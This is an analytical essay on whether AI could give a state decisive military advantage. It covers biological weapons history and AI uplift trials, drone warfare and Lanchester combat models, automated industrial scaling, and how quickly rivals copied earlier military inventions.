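Only about two dozen countries have run organised biological weapons programmes since 1900 (Cross and Carus, 2025, *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*). Most employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. The Soviet programme was the main exception, with tens of thousands of staff over more than six decades. Even so, historians have found so little Soviet writing on how to use the weapons in battle that they question whether the armed forces ever worked it out. Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War remain the only large-scale use of biological weapons.

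Some of these programmes began without a clear military purpose. Cross and Carus describe scientific advisers in Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States who saw that disease could in theory become a weapon but had only vague ideas about how an army would use it. The Allies built biological weapons in the Second World War partly out of fear, so that they could respond to a German attack, although Germany's work was less advanced than they believed. After the war, most new programmes belonged to intelligence and security services, which were mainly interested in assassination.

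Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, lists the main military drawbacks of biological weapons: their effects are delayed and hard to predict, the attacker's own troops may fall ill, and the area may stay contaminated. The delay makes them of little use for stopping an army that is already advancing. The target might also retaliate in kind or with nuclear weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing or possessing these weapons. Cross and Carus think the ban matters less than the weapons' limited usefulness, because governments readily give up things they don't value. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its programme, which supports their view in one respect. The United States, Britain and France gave up their biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones.

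Koblentz argues that biological weapons have some military value. He says people have generalised too much from the American decision to renounce them in 1969, which was easy for a country with powerful nuclear and conventional forces. A weaker state that wanted to overturn the existing order might find them useful in support of a conventional attack. That would give it an advantage in a regional war, but one far short of dominance.

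States display their nuclear weapons to frighten rivals but hide or abandon their biological ones, which suggests that they see little use in biological weapons. Cross and Carus treat the near absence of biological warfare as a sign of the same thing, but by itself that is weaker evidence, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 either, and governments value those highly.

Counts of national programmes vary with the standard of proof.

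| Period | Number of states | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Between the world wars | 7 with programmes | Cross and Carus |
| 1972 | 4 suspected | Koblentz |
| Late 1970s | 10 with programmes, the highest number at any time | Cross and Carus |
| Early 2000s | 13 suspected | Koblentz |
| 2025 | 2 with programmes according to the US government, or 4 if Iran and China are added | Cross and Carus |

Koblentz found a threefold rise in suspected biological weapons programmes after 1972, but such suspicions often prove wrong. Cross and Carus think the number of programmes has fallen to a historic low. However, they also say that intelligence services can hardly detect a small secret programme, which weakens this claim. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection from the non-profit NTI, examined 44 states and judged that 23 had, or probably had, a programme at some point.

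### Why a secret weapon is a poor threat

Koblentz argues that biological weapons can't provide the certain retaliation that deterrence depends on, even though some could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb. Engineers know the effects of a nuclear explosion from long testing, but no state can realistically test a biological weapon at full scale. A state hit by surprise also can't choose good conditions for retaliating with one.

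Secrecy also makes biological weapons less useful as a deterrent. A state has to reveal its weapon to deter a rival, but doing so gives the rival time to prepare vaccines and treatments. In the late 1960s, North Korea reportedly behaved more aggressively because it believed that its new chemical and biological weapons would restrain the United States, but the Americans didn't know about the weapons and responded forcefully. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq held missiles with chemical and biological warheads in reserve and had authorised their commanders to fire if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or they lost contact with the leadership. The United States and Israel learned of this only in 1995.

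A state that invented a better weapon with AI's help would face the same dilemma. It could use the weapon without warning, or reveal it and make it less effective. It could not threaten its rivals with the weapon for years, as nuclear powers do with their missiles.

### What the uplift trials found

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the largest laboratory trial of AI's effect on beginners, which ran from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

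*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gives the full results and found no benefit from AI on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, which was completing all the core tasks. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. But AI users needed less time and fewer attempts on one task, and Active Site reports that they did better on 16 of 17 smaller measures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

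Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI having cut the true completion rate by three-quarters or nearly tripled it. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but it doesn't rule out a large effect on the few who came close.

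AI made a much clearer difference to work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only ordinary internet access on a range of biology tests. AI raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent (the study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio). Beginners with AI often scored close to or above the level of human experts. On one test that required long written answers, the two groups did about equally well.

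The gap between the two trials matters because AI had done so well on written questions. A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trials suggest that AI had so far mainly improved knowledge of the answers rather than the ability to carry out the work.

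Neither trial provides much evidence about states. A government would employ experienced scientists, who already have the manual skills that the beginners lacked and can tell when an AI is wrong. A planning exercise that Anthropic published in 2026 is more relevant because its participants were biologists with doctorates. Those who used AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet, though assessors did not consider even the best plans fully workable. The exercise tested planning, so it does not show how much AI would help such people in a laboratory.

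The laboratory trial also can't show that current models are harmless, because the models it used were more than a year old by December 2026 and newer ones can do much longer pieces of work by themselves. However, even better models need someone or something to do the physical work.

### The risk levels that AI companies assign

AI companies have been more cautious than the laboratory results alone would require. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical risk, also as a precaution. Neither company had shown that a beginner could make such a weapon with its model's help.

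Both ratings concern people with little expertise. The companies' next levels up are more relevant to military advantage. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes helping experts to create highly dangerous new threats, and Anthropic's policy at the time had a level for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately well-funded state. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 had not reached that level. These judgements apply to models from 2025, and each rating covers only how much that company's model would help, so it can't show whether the resulting weapon would win a war.

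Britain's AI Security Institute measures specific abilities and does not give a comparable grade. It reported in 2025 that the best models had become better than specialists with PhDs at troubleshooting laboratory work.

### Does AI help states or small groups more?

Hendrycks and colleagues treat biological weapons as a terrorist threat and fear that AI will give small groups abilities that only governments used to have. They also think attackers have the advantage, because a disease spreads on its own while defenders need time to develop a cure.

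In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a single release could kill most people on Earth unless the world had made substantial preparations. If they are right, AI could greatly increase the danger to everyone without giving any one state an advantage.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon similarly worries slightly less about states than about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents. The threat of retaliation can restrain states because they have cities and governments to lose, and so can arms control and concern for their own people's safety. Small groups may have none of these reasons to hold back. If one person in 100 million wanted to start a deadly epidemic, there would be about 80 such people worldwide. Fearon therefore expects wider access to weapons of mass destruction to affect security more than any advantage AI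 gives a leading state.

Koblentz reports that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to carry out biological attacks about a dozen times in the early 1990s. Every attempt failed, and the authorities learned of them only years later, when the cult's leaders were on trial. The cult's lack of skill protected the public, and AI might weaken that kind of protection.

Cross and Carus doubt that better technology will make states want these weapons. They point out that biology has advanced enormously in recent decades without a matching rise in national programmes. AI might help with design, but a state would still need an experienced organisation and repeated physical tests. In October 2025 they called AI's effect on the threat "untested and unproven". The laboratory trial published four months later was a first real test of that effect, but only on beginners.

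Governments may nevertheless be exploring military uses of AI in biology. The Washington Times (2025) reported a US State Department allegation that China's military was using AI in biological research with potential military applications. The allegation is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that AI has produced a usable weapon. Cross and Carus give several examples of governments badly misjudging other countries' biological weapons programmes. Western governments seem to have had no idea how large Japan's was, and American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet one near the end of the Cold War.

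### If a state could protect only its own people

A contagious weapon could spread to the attacker's own population, which is one of the strongest reasons not to use one. A state that could protect its population when its rivals could not protect theirs would have much less reason to hold back, so one-sided protection is the most worrying case for the balance between states. Koblentz notes that an aggressor has a head start in defence because it can prepare for retaliation before it attacks.

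A state might seek such protection through a weapon that harmed only certain people. Fearon counts this as a risk but doubts it would work well, because people vary so much genetically and immune systems are so complex. Populations also mix, so any large country that used such a weapon would have to expect victims among its own citizens and allies.

The other way would be to vaccinate its own population in advance. If a country of 300 million people vaccinated 95 per cent of them with a vaccine that protected 95 per cent of recipients, about 29 million people would remain unprotected. Some would escape infection because fewer people around them could pass it on, but the government would still be risking millions of its citizens' lives.

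Real campaigns have fallen far short of this. Before the 2003 Iraq war, the United States began vaccinating soldiers and health workers against a disease it feared an enemy might use. Koblentz reports that the campaign reached more than 500,000 military personnel, but fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 civilians it was meant to cover. Armed forces can order their members to take part, but a government would have to persuade most civilians. A national campaign could also hardly stay secret. Rivals would ask what it was for, and could obtain the vaccine and study it.

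Even if an attacker could fully protect its own people from the disease, that would not stop nuclear retaliation. Disease works over days or weeks, so the victim's leaders would have time to order a nuclear strike. The attacker might hope that nobody could trace the outbreak. Koblentz considers the difficulty of tracing an attack a serious weakness of deterrence, since a third country could even stage one to start a war between two others. In a worldwide epidemic, however, the one country whose people stayed healthy would be the obvious suspect.

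Protection gives one side less of an advantage if everybody else is protected too. A vaccine usually works against a single disease, so a defender has to guess the threat correctly or wait until it appears. Koblentz wrote in 2004 that a new vaccine typically took eight to ten years to develop, several times as long as a weapon. The first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year, and AI might shorten development further, but manufacturing and distributing enough doses would still take time.

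Protective equipment is useful sooner than a vaccine because the defender doesn't need to know which disease is coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling it, installing germ-killing ultraviolet lights indoors, and building systems to identify and track new diseases. Early detection would give people time to put on the equipment and avoid one another while scientists worked on a vaccine. These measures would also help against natural epidemics and terrorist attacks, and they don't threaten other countries.

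### Feasibility, dates and likely responses

Biological weapons that could kill very large numbers of people have been feasible since the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union developed ways to use them on a large scale. AI could plausibly help a well-equipped state make more dangerous ones within the next decade, though no published trial supports a more exact date. Small groups gaining access to such weapons may become a danger sooner, because a group that only wants to cause deaths doesn't need a weapon reliable enough for military use.

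A decisive advantage over nuclear-armed rivals is much less plausible, and neither the historical record nor the trials provide a basis for estimating when it could happen. The attacker would need a weapon it could rely on without a full test, protection for its own population that rivals didn't share, and a separate way to stop nuclear retaliation. AI might help with the first two, but progress in biology would not stop nuclear retaliation.

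Other states could copy the technology fairly easily. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1993 that more than 100 countries were capable of developing biological weapons, and NTI expects controls on materials or knowledge to have trouble stopping states. But copying would help little, because a state's own biological weapons would not protect it from a rival's. A threatened state would gain more from better detection, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production, while keeping its nuclear forces safe. It could start on these defences before it knew what its rival was building, which matters because intelligence services have often failed to find out.

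## What combat and attrition models show about mass-produced autonomous weapons

Armies now use drones every day, unlike biological weapons, which states have rarely used. An autonomous weapon chooses or follows its target without a person controlling each step. Early versions are already in use in Ukraine, so the evidence about these weapons comes from combat as well as theory. But people still steer most of today's drones, while writers on decisive advantage tend to imagine millions of weapons that operate without pilots and are built in fully automated factories.

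### Drones in combat

Azerbaijan's 44-day war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 shows how much an early adopter of drones can gain. Azerbaijan used Turkish armed drones and Israeli drones that crash into their targets to destroy tanks, artillery and air defences. It won back most of the territory it had lost in the 1990s, some of it through the ceasefire terms. Azerbaijan also had a larger military budget and Turkey's support, so drones don't explain the whole result.

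A better-armed opponent soon reduced the advantage. Ukraine used the same Turkish drone successfully in the first weeks after Russia invaded in February 2022, but Russian air defences and jamming then made it too risky to fly near the front.

Both sides turned to small, expendable drones. An essay on The Republic of Agora (2025) describes the growth in drone warfare as "a change in quantity that became a change in quality". The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies into a target using video from the drone's camera. Denain and Rivière report in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that production of these drones began in small workshops and grew to more than two million a year.

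Researchers at RUSI estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets, and that most of those that hit an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. Yet they credited small drones with 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. If 30 per cent of drones reached their targets and 40 per cent of those destroyed the vehicle, an army would need about eight drones for each vehicle destroyed. At roughly $500 each, those drones would cost about $4,000, while the vehicle may have cost millions.

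Artillery has still mattered a great deal. A RAND study of the war found that armies had relied mainly on artillery fire for mass, although it described this as changing.

Drones used in combat still have limited autonomy. Many Ukrainian drones can fly the last few hundred metres by themselves if jamming cuts the link to the pilot, but few can do much more. As late as August 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) described the cheap drones in Ukraine and the Middle East as semi-autonomous. Combat has therefore provided little evidence about large swarms that choose their own targets.

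Countermeasures now go beyond jamming and nets, and new ones have appeared within months. Russia responded to jamming in 2024 with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and Ukraine was making its own in large numbers in 2025. Ukraine also began using small interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars each, against Russia's long-range attack drones, which cost tens of thousands.

### RAND's case for numbers over quality

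*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND paper, examines how AI might affect four military contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. It recommends that American forces use AI to support mass, deception, local initiative and resistance to cyber attack.

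Combat models show that a larger force can defeat one with better weapons. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example in which 300 autonomous fighters lose to 950 cheaper enemy aircraft, even though each fighter is nine times as effective as an enemy aircraft. The calculation uses a law that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War.

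Lanchester reasoned that when everyone can aim at everyone else, a larger force benefits both from firing more shots and from spreading the enemy's fire over more targets. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains that doubling a force used to double its power, but quadruples it with modern weapons.

Suppose side A has A aircraft of effectiveness a, and side B has B aircraft of effectiveness b. A loses aircraft at the rate bB, and B loses them at the rate aA. The quantity aA² − bB² then stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product of quality and number squared wins:

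- The better aircraft score 9 × 300² = 810,000.
- The cheaper aircraft score 1 × 950² = 902,500.

The difference is 92,500, which is about 304 squared. The cheaper force would therefore destroy all 300 opponents and lose about 646 aircraft, leaving about 304.

A robotic fleet could also cost less than a crewed one. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 robotic fighters cost about as much as 202 crewed ones. AI makes these savings possible because a robotic fighter needs no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile.

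However, the example is close to a draw, which would occur at 900 cheap aircraft. The better aircraft would win if they were 11 times as effective instead of nine. RAND takes the figure of nine from Germany's Me 262 jet and the American P-51 in 1945, and suggests that no side is likely to do much better against a sophisticated rival. But History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* discusses an earlier RAND analysis with a quality advantage of 27 to 1. With that advantage, the cheaper force would need about 1,560 aircraft, which would cost more than the 300 better ones.

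The study's other findings also give little reason to rely on having the cleverest AI. RAND expects AI to help forces hide by coordinating decoys and false signals, for much the same reasons Geist gives. It expects local commanders to remain important because they know things that headquarters doesn't. AI might help cyber defenders by removing flaws from software before anyone uses it, although an enemy could attack the defending AI. According to ScienceBlog, the authors think the advantage may go to whichever side reorganises its forces best.

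### When the square law fails

The square law applies only if every aircraft can always shoot at any enemy and switches to a new target as soon as it destroys one. Both forces must also fight all at once, with constant effectiveness, and never retreat. Real forces often arrive in stages, lose contact with each other or waste shots on targets that another shooter has already hit.

If the fighting breaks up into separate duels, extra numbers no longer bring the double gain. A force's strength is then the quality of its units times their number, which is Lanchester's linear law. The table compares the same two forces under different assumptions.

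| Assumptions | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| Square law, quality advantage of 9 | 950 cheaper aircraft | 304 |
| Square law, quality advantage of 11 | 300 better aircraft | 89 |
| Square law, quality advantage of 9, cheaper aircraft arrive in two equal waves | 300 better aircraft | 200 |
| Linear law, quality advantage of 9 | 300 better aircraft | 194 |

The choice between the two laws matters more than any plausible error in the cost of a drone. Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the Royal Air Force's journal, tested the square law against data from several air campaigns. They found that air combat did not follow it and that the relation between numbers and losses differed between attackers and defenders. Their data come from crewed aircraft, and robots that share information instantly might fit Lanchester's assumptions better. Still, their finding is a serious objection to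 RAND's example, which is also about air combat and takes its quality figure from a war fought with crewed systems.

Another reason the square law fits one-way drones badly is that each can attack only once. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, developed "salvo equations" for missiles, which have the same limit. In the equations' simplest form, damage depends on how many weapons arrive together minus how many the defence can stop. If a base can stop 200 drones at a time and reload between attacks, ten separate attacks of 200 do no damage, while a single attack of 400 gets 200 drones through. Numbers can therefore matter a great deal even where the square law doesn't apply, but only when the attacker can coordinate its drones and the defender can't expand its defences in time.

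### Factories that build more factories

An advantage in numbers depends on manufacturing capacity. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, and that output had been doubling every 33 months. If demand rose hugely at the end of 2027, they think production could reach 100 to 200 million a year three years later without meeting especially hard limits, and that 300 to 500 million is physically plausible. Propellers, and possibly chips, would run short first. Military drones would also need explosives, and American and European production of artillery shells grew by only about 70 per cent a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

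These estimates assume that people run the factories. The research organisation Forethought has studied what might happen if AI ran them instead, which it calls an industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally molecular machinery takes over, if anyone can make it work. They discuss a case for output eventually doubling every week.

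In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) gives a more cautious calculation that assumes no new production technology. He used US government tables that record what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017. Today, building more factories achieves little if nobody can staff them. If robots could do all the work, the economy could reinvest most of its output in more machines. Binder calculates that physical production would then double about once a year, or in under two years after allowing for construction delays.

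The first doubling would take longer because today's economy makes few robots and the machine tools needed to build them are scarce. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. There would be enough minerals for a much larger economy, but cheap oil would run out after production had grown severalfold. An economy that avoided fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year, because solar panels and batteries take so much industry to build.

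Binder writes that a two-year head start would mean four times the production, which is true only once output is doubling every year. The next table shows how the advantage changes when output grows more slowly, assuming that forces are proportional to output and individual weapons are equally good.

| Time for output to double | Advantage in output from a two-year head start | Advantage in strength under the square law |
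|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times | 16 times |
| 2 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 4 years | 1.4 times | 2 times |

The starting size of each economy matters too. China's manufacturing output is already more than one and a half times America's, so if production took four years to double, a two-year American lead would not make up the difference. The leader's relative advantage also stops growing once a rival is expanding at the same rate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes its conclusions as speculative, explores whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive advantage by pulling far enough ahead economically, without any aggression. For that to happen, the leader's growth would have to keep accelerating, or it would have to deny its rivals materials and machines.

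### Would overwhelming numbers defeat a nuclear state?

Against a country without nuclear weapons, a fourfold or sixteenfold advantage in modern arms could be decisive. Even then, military superiority may not produce the political result the stronger side wants. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that air power failed yet again in the war on Iran, even with help from AI.

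Against a nuclear-armed country, the drones would also have to destroy its nuclear forces, as Aschenbrenner imagines. The one partial precedent is Ukraine's attack on several Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, which used 117 small drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft, including long-range bombers, and destroyed about 10.

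The attack shows that cheap drones can damage part of a superpower's nuclear force, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the bombers were in the open at known bases. Small drones carry too little explosive to break open a missile silo, and flying drones can't reach a submerged submarine. Mobile launchers are easier to damage than silos, but the attacker would first have to find them. Drones could help find them, though the defender could use its own drones to protect them.

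Ukrainian troops also entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held part of it for months without provoking a nuclear strike. A state with far better conventional forces might therefore win limited wars against a nuclear power, especially over land its rival did not consider vital, but its dominance would be only subnuclear.

### Attack or defence

In Ukraine, drones have so far mainly helped the defender. They can easily spot and hit troops and vehicles that gather for an attack. Russia captured less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025 despite heavy losses. Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to take.

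In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) argues that drone swarms could restore the advantage to the attacker if commanders had a clear plan for using them. He considers how American forces might use them in the Baltics, the South China Sea and Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. The salvo equations partly support his argument, since a large enough swarm can overwhelm a defence at one point before the defender can bring in more interceptors. But the attacker's troops still have to occupy the ground afterwards, while the defender's surviving drones search for them. The first side to use large swarms well might win a campaign, as Azerbaijan did, even if attacking does not become easier in general.

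Cheap interceptors would shift the advantage back towards the defender. But their range is usually short, so a country would need them at every base, power station and city, while an attacker could choose where to concentrate its weapons. Small countries with few important sites might be easier to defend this way than large ones.

### Dates, copying and countering

Mass-produced autonomous weapons need the least new science of all the candidates. Given current production and the pace of progress in AI, armies could plausibly have millions of largely autonomous drones by 2030. Factories that expand with almost no human labour are much less certain. Binder says nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and even after it arrived, total production would take several years to double. If AGI arrived around 2030, a large advantage from automated arms production would be more likely in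 the middle or late 2030s than earlier.

Rivals could easily copy the drones. Many parts are ordinary commercial products, and Ukraine and Russia have repeatedly adopted each other's designs. Copying the industry behind them would be harder for most countries, but perhaps not for China. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory can take six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in the West, although Western companies could convert existing car plants in six to ten months. The US Army wants at least a million drones by 2028 but lacks a domestic industry of that size. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could achieve industrial dominance even if another country developed AGI first. Mass-produced autonomous weapons might therefore favour the second country to develop advanced AI, if it had more factories than the first.

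Nets, jamming and interceptors have proved to be cheap and quick ways to counter individual drones. More autonomy would make jamming less useful, but nets and interceptors would still work. For a country that relies on conventional forces alone, it is much harder to counter a rival that makes several times as many weapons every year. A nuclear-armed country would not have to match that production, provided its ability to retaliate survived.

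## How quickly rivals copied or countered earlier military inventions

Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's small drones within months, but rivals have taken years to copy more demanding weapons. The table lists five leads that the United States held after 1945. The dates for the two bombs are for the first full tests, the American date for guided bombs is for first use in combat, and all other dates are for entry into service.

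| Invention | United States | First rival | Gap | How the rival responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years | Espionage and a crash programme |
| Hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years | Mostly parallel work |
| Missiles that aim each warhead at a separate target | 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | 5 years | Parallel work, perhaps helped by imported machine tools |
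| Laser-guided bombs | 1968 | Soviet Union, mid-1970s | About 7 years | Parallel work, along with smoke and decoys |
| Stealth aircraft | 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years | Espionage and long development; Serbia found a counter in 1999 |

These gaps are a poor guide to the average invention, since four of them involve the same two superpowers. Most countries never copied the atomic bomb, and only nine have it today. The length of a gap also depends on what counts as the same weapon. The Soviet Union tested a weaker type of hydrogen bomb in August 1953, nine months after the first American one. An aircraft could carry the Soviet bomb, but the American device was far too heavy for that. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service 34 years after the American F-117, but only 12 years after the F-22, which it resembles more closely.

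Buying American machinery may have helped the Soviet Union develop its multiple-warhead missiles. In 1972 the US government let a Vermont company sell the Soviets 164 machines for grinding tiny ball bearings, which are used in missile guidance. Critics later blamed the sale for the accuracy of Soviet missiles, although others doubted that it made much difference.

A rival that copies an invention may gain more from it than the inventor did. The United States introduced missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the Soviet Union copied them. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser when the United States introduced the missiles, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. By the late 1970s, American officials feared that part of the Soviet force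 could destroy most American missile silos.

In March 1999 a Serbian crew shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft with a type of missile system that the Soviet Union had introduced in 1961. According to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Russia and China examined the lost aircraft extensively. But the Serbs never shot down another F-117, and NATO's bombing continued. Russia was more effective against the satellite-guided Excalibur shells that the United States gave Ukraine, using jamming to cut their success rate to below 10 per cent.

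### The American nuclear monopoly

For 49 months after July 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union still behaved as if it were free to act during that time. It rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. According to figures the government later declassified, it had 2 at the end of 1945, 9 a year later, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Trained teams needed days to assemble each early bomb, and in early 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry one.

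Even the larger stockpile of 1949 might not have won a war. That year a committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The Soviet Union had kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people.

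American leaders also knew too little about the Soviet Union. Their planners had few recent maps or photographs of its interior and relied partly on pictures the Germans had taken during the war. They also expected the American monopoly to last longer than it did, which gave them little reason to hurry to use it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

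Soviet leaders were better informed because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave them details of the bomb's design and some figures on American production. From those figures they could infer that the stockpile was small. It is hard to coerce a rival with a weapon if the rival knows that few exist.

The third reason was political restraint. President Truman kept the bombs in civilian custody and refused to hand them over to the armed forces during the Berlin crisis. The United States had cut its forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million. Attacking a recent ally would have been hard to justify to voters and might have provoked a Soviet invasion of the European countries the Americans wanted to protect.

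The shortage of bombs is probably enough to explain why the United States did not force the Soviet Union to submit in the first three years, when even a ruthless president could not have done so. It explains much less about the years that followed. By the end of 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five, yet Truman neither attacked the Soviet Union nor used the bomb in the Korean War. Restraint and fear for western Europe must have mattered more by then. If the United States ever held a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense, it was probably in the early 1950s, when it had lost its monopoly but still had many times as many bombs as the Soviet Union.

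The Soviet effort also shows that a country with a stolen design still has much work to do. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American one, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved a year or two. But the Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium and build reactors. Uranium captured in Germany helped to start its first reactor, and the first one built to produce plutonium for bombs began operating in June 1948, 14 months before the first Soviet bomb test.

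### Why some weapons spread and others don't

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2010 that two barriers determine how a military innovation spreads. One is its cost, and the other is how much an organisation has to change in order to use it. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* sets out how Horowitz applied this to several cases:

- Nuclear weapons are expensive, but armed forces can adopt them without much reorganisation. A country can pay for them gradually, and even a crude bomb gives it enormous power. Many countries that could have built one relied on an alliance with the United States instead.
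- Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require a navy to learn a new way of fighting. Most countries preferred to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles.
- Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to reorganise itself. Older groups such as the Provisional IRA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

A newcomer can sometimes adopt an innovation more easily than an established power. When Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, the ship made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Horowitz argues that this eventually helped Germany, which had a smaller old fleet to abandon. AI that made engineering cheap would lower the financial barrier to adoption that Horowitz describes, but not necessarily the organizational one, so the inventor might lose its lead to a country whose armed forces changed faster.

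Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, see the difficulty of the engineering as a third barrier. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), they argue that the increased complexity of weapons hinders imitators more than global trade and modern communications help them. They compare Germany's imitation of the Dreadnought with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. Germany had a comparable battleship in service within three years. China took much longer, even though it had foreign investment, commercial technology and large-scale espionage to help it.

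They argue that this is because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it through experience and have never fully written it down. In an interview with Gady (2019), Mauro Gilli lists faults that can ruin a modern weapon, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or a slight error in tightening a fastener. The risk of such a fault grows with the number of parts. If an aircraft had 300,000 parts and each had a one-in-a-million chance of a serious fault, about a quarter of the aircraft would have at least one. Gilli says that China had spent more than $20 billion on jet engines in a decade and that its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests.

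Robert Farley, another scholar of military technology, objected that China was nevertheless ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that second place may be worth little in a contest between stealth and detection, because a tiny defect can make an aircraft visible to radar. This is a good argument about two fighters meeting in the air, but a weaker one about a whole war, in which the less advanced side may have more aircraft and fight closer to home.

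China has also advanced since the Gillis wrote. By the mid-2020s it had built more than 200 J-20s and was fitting them with Chinese engines. Testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* had already attributed the improvement in China's weapons to better manufacturing and to foreign technology obtained through trade and espionage. The Gillis claimed that imitation took far longer than political scientists assumed, not that it was impossible, and 34 years is consistent with their claim.

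Drones have proved more useful in war than Mauro Gilli suggested in 2019, when he said that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", partly because basic countermeasures worked and reliable drones were hard to build. Azerbaijan used drones to win a war the following year, and small workshops in Ukraine later built them in huge numbers. Complexity protects a lead only when a simpler version of the weapon would be little use. A rival's first space-based interceptors might be useless if they were slightly too slow, but a crude attack drone can still destroy a tank.

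### Copying the AI instead of the weapon

A rival could also copy the AI that designed a weapon and ask it for the same design, or for a countermeasure. This would avoid part of the difficulty that the Gillis describe. In War on the Rocks, they quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". But an AI's skill is stored in files, as weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copied those files could gain knowledge that once took thousands of engineers decades to acquire. Some of that knowledge would still lie with the factory workers who carry out the design and in the machines they use.

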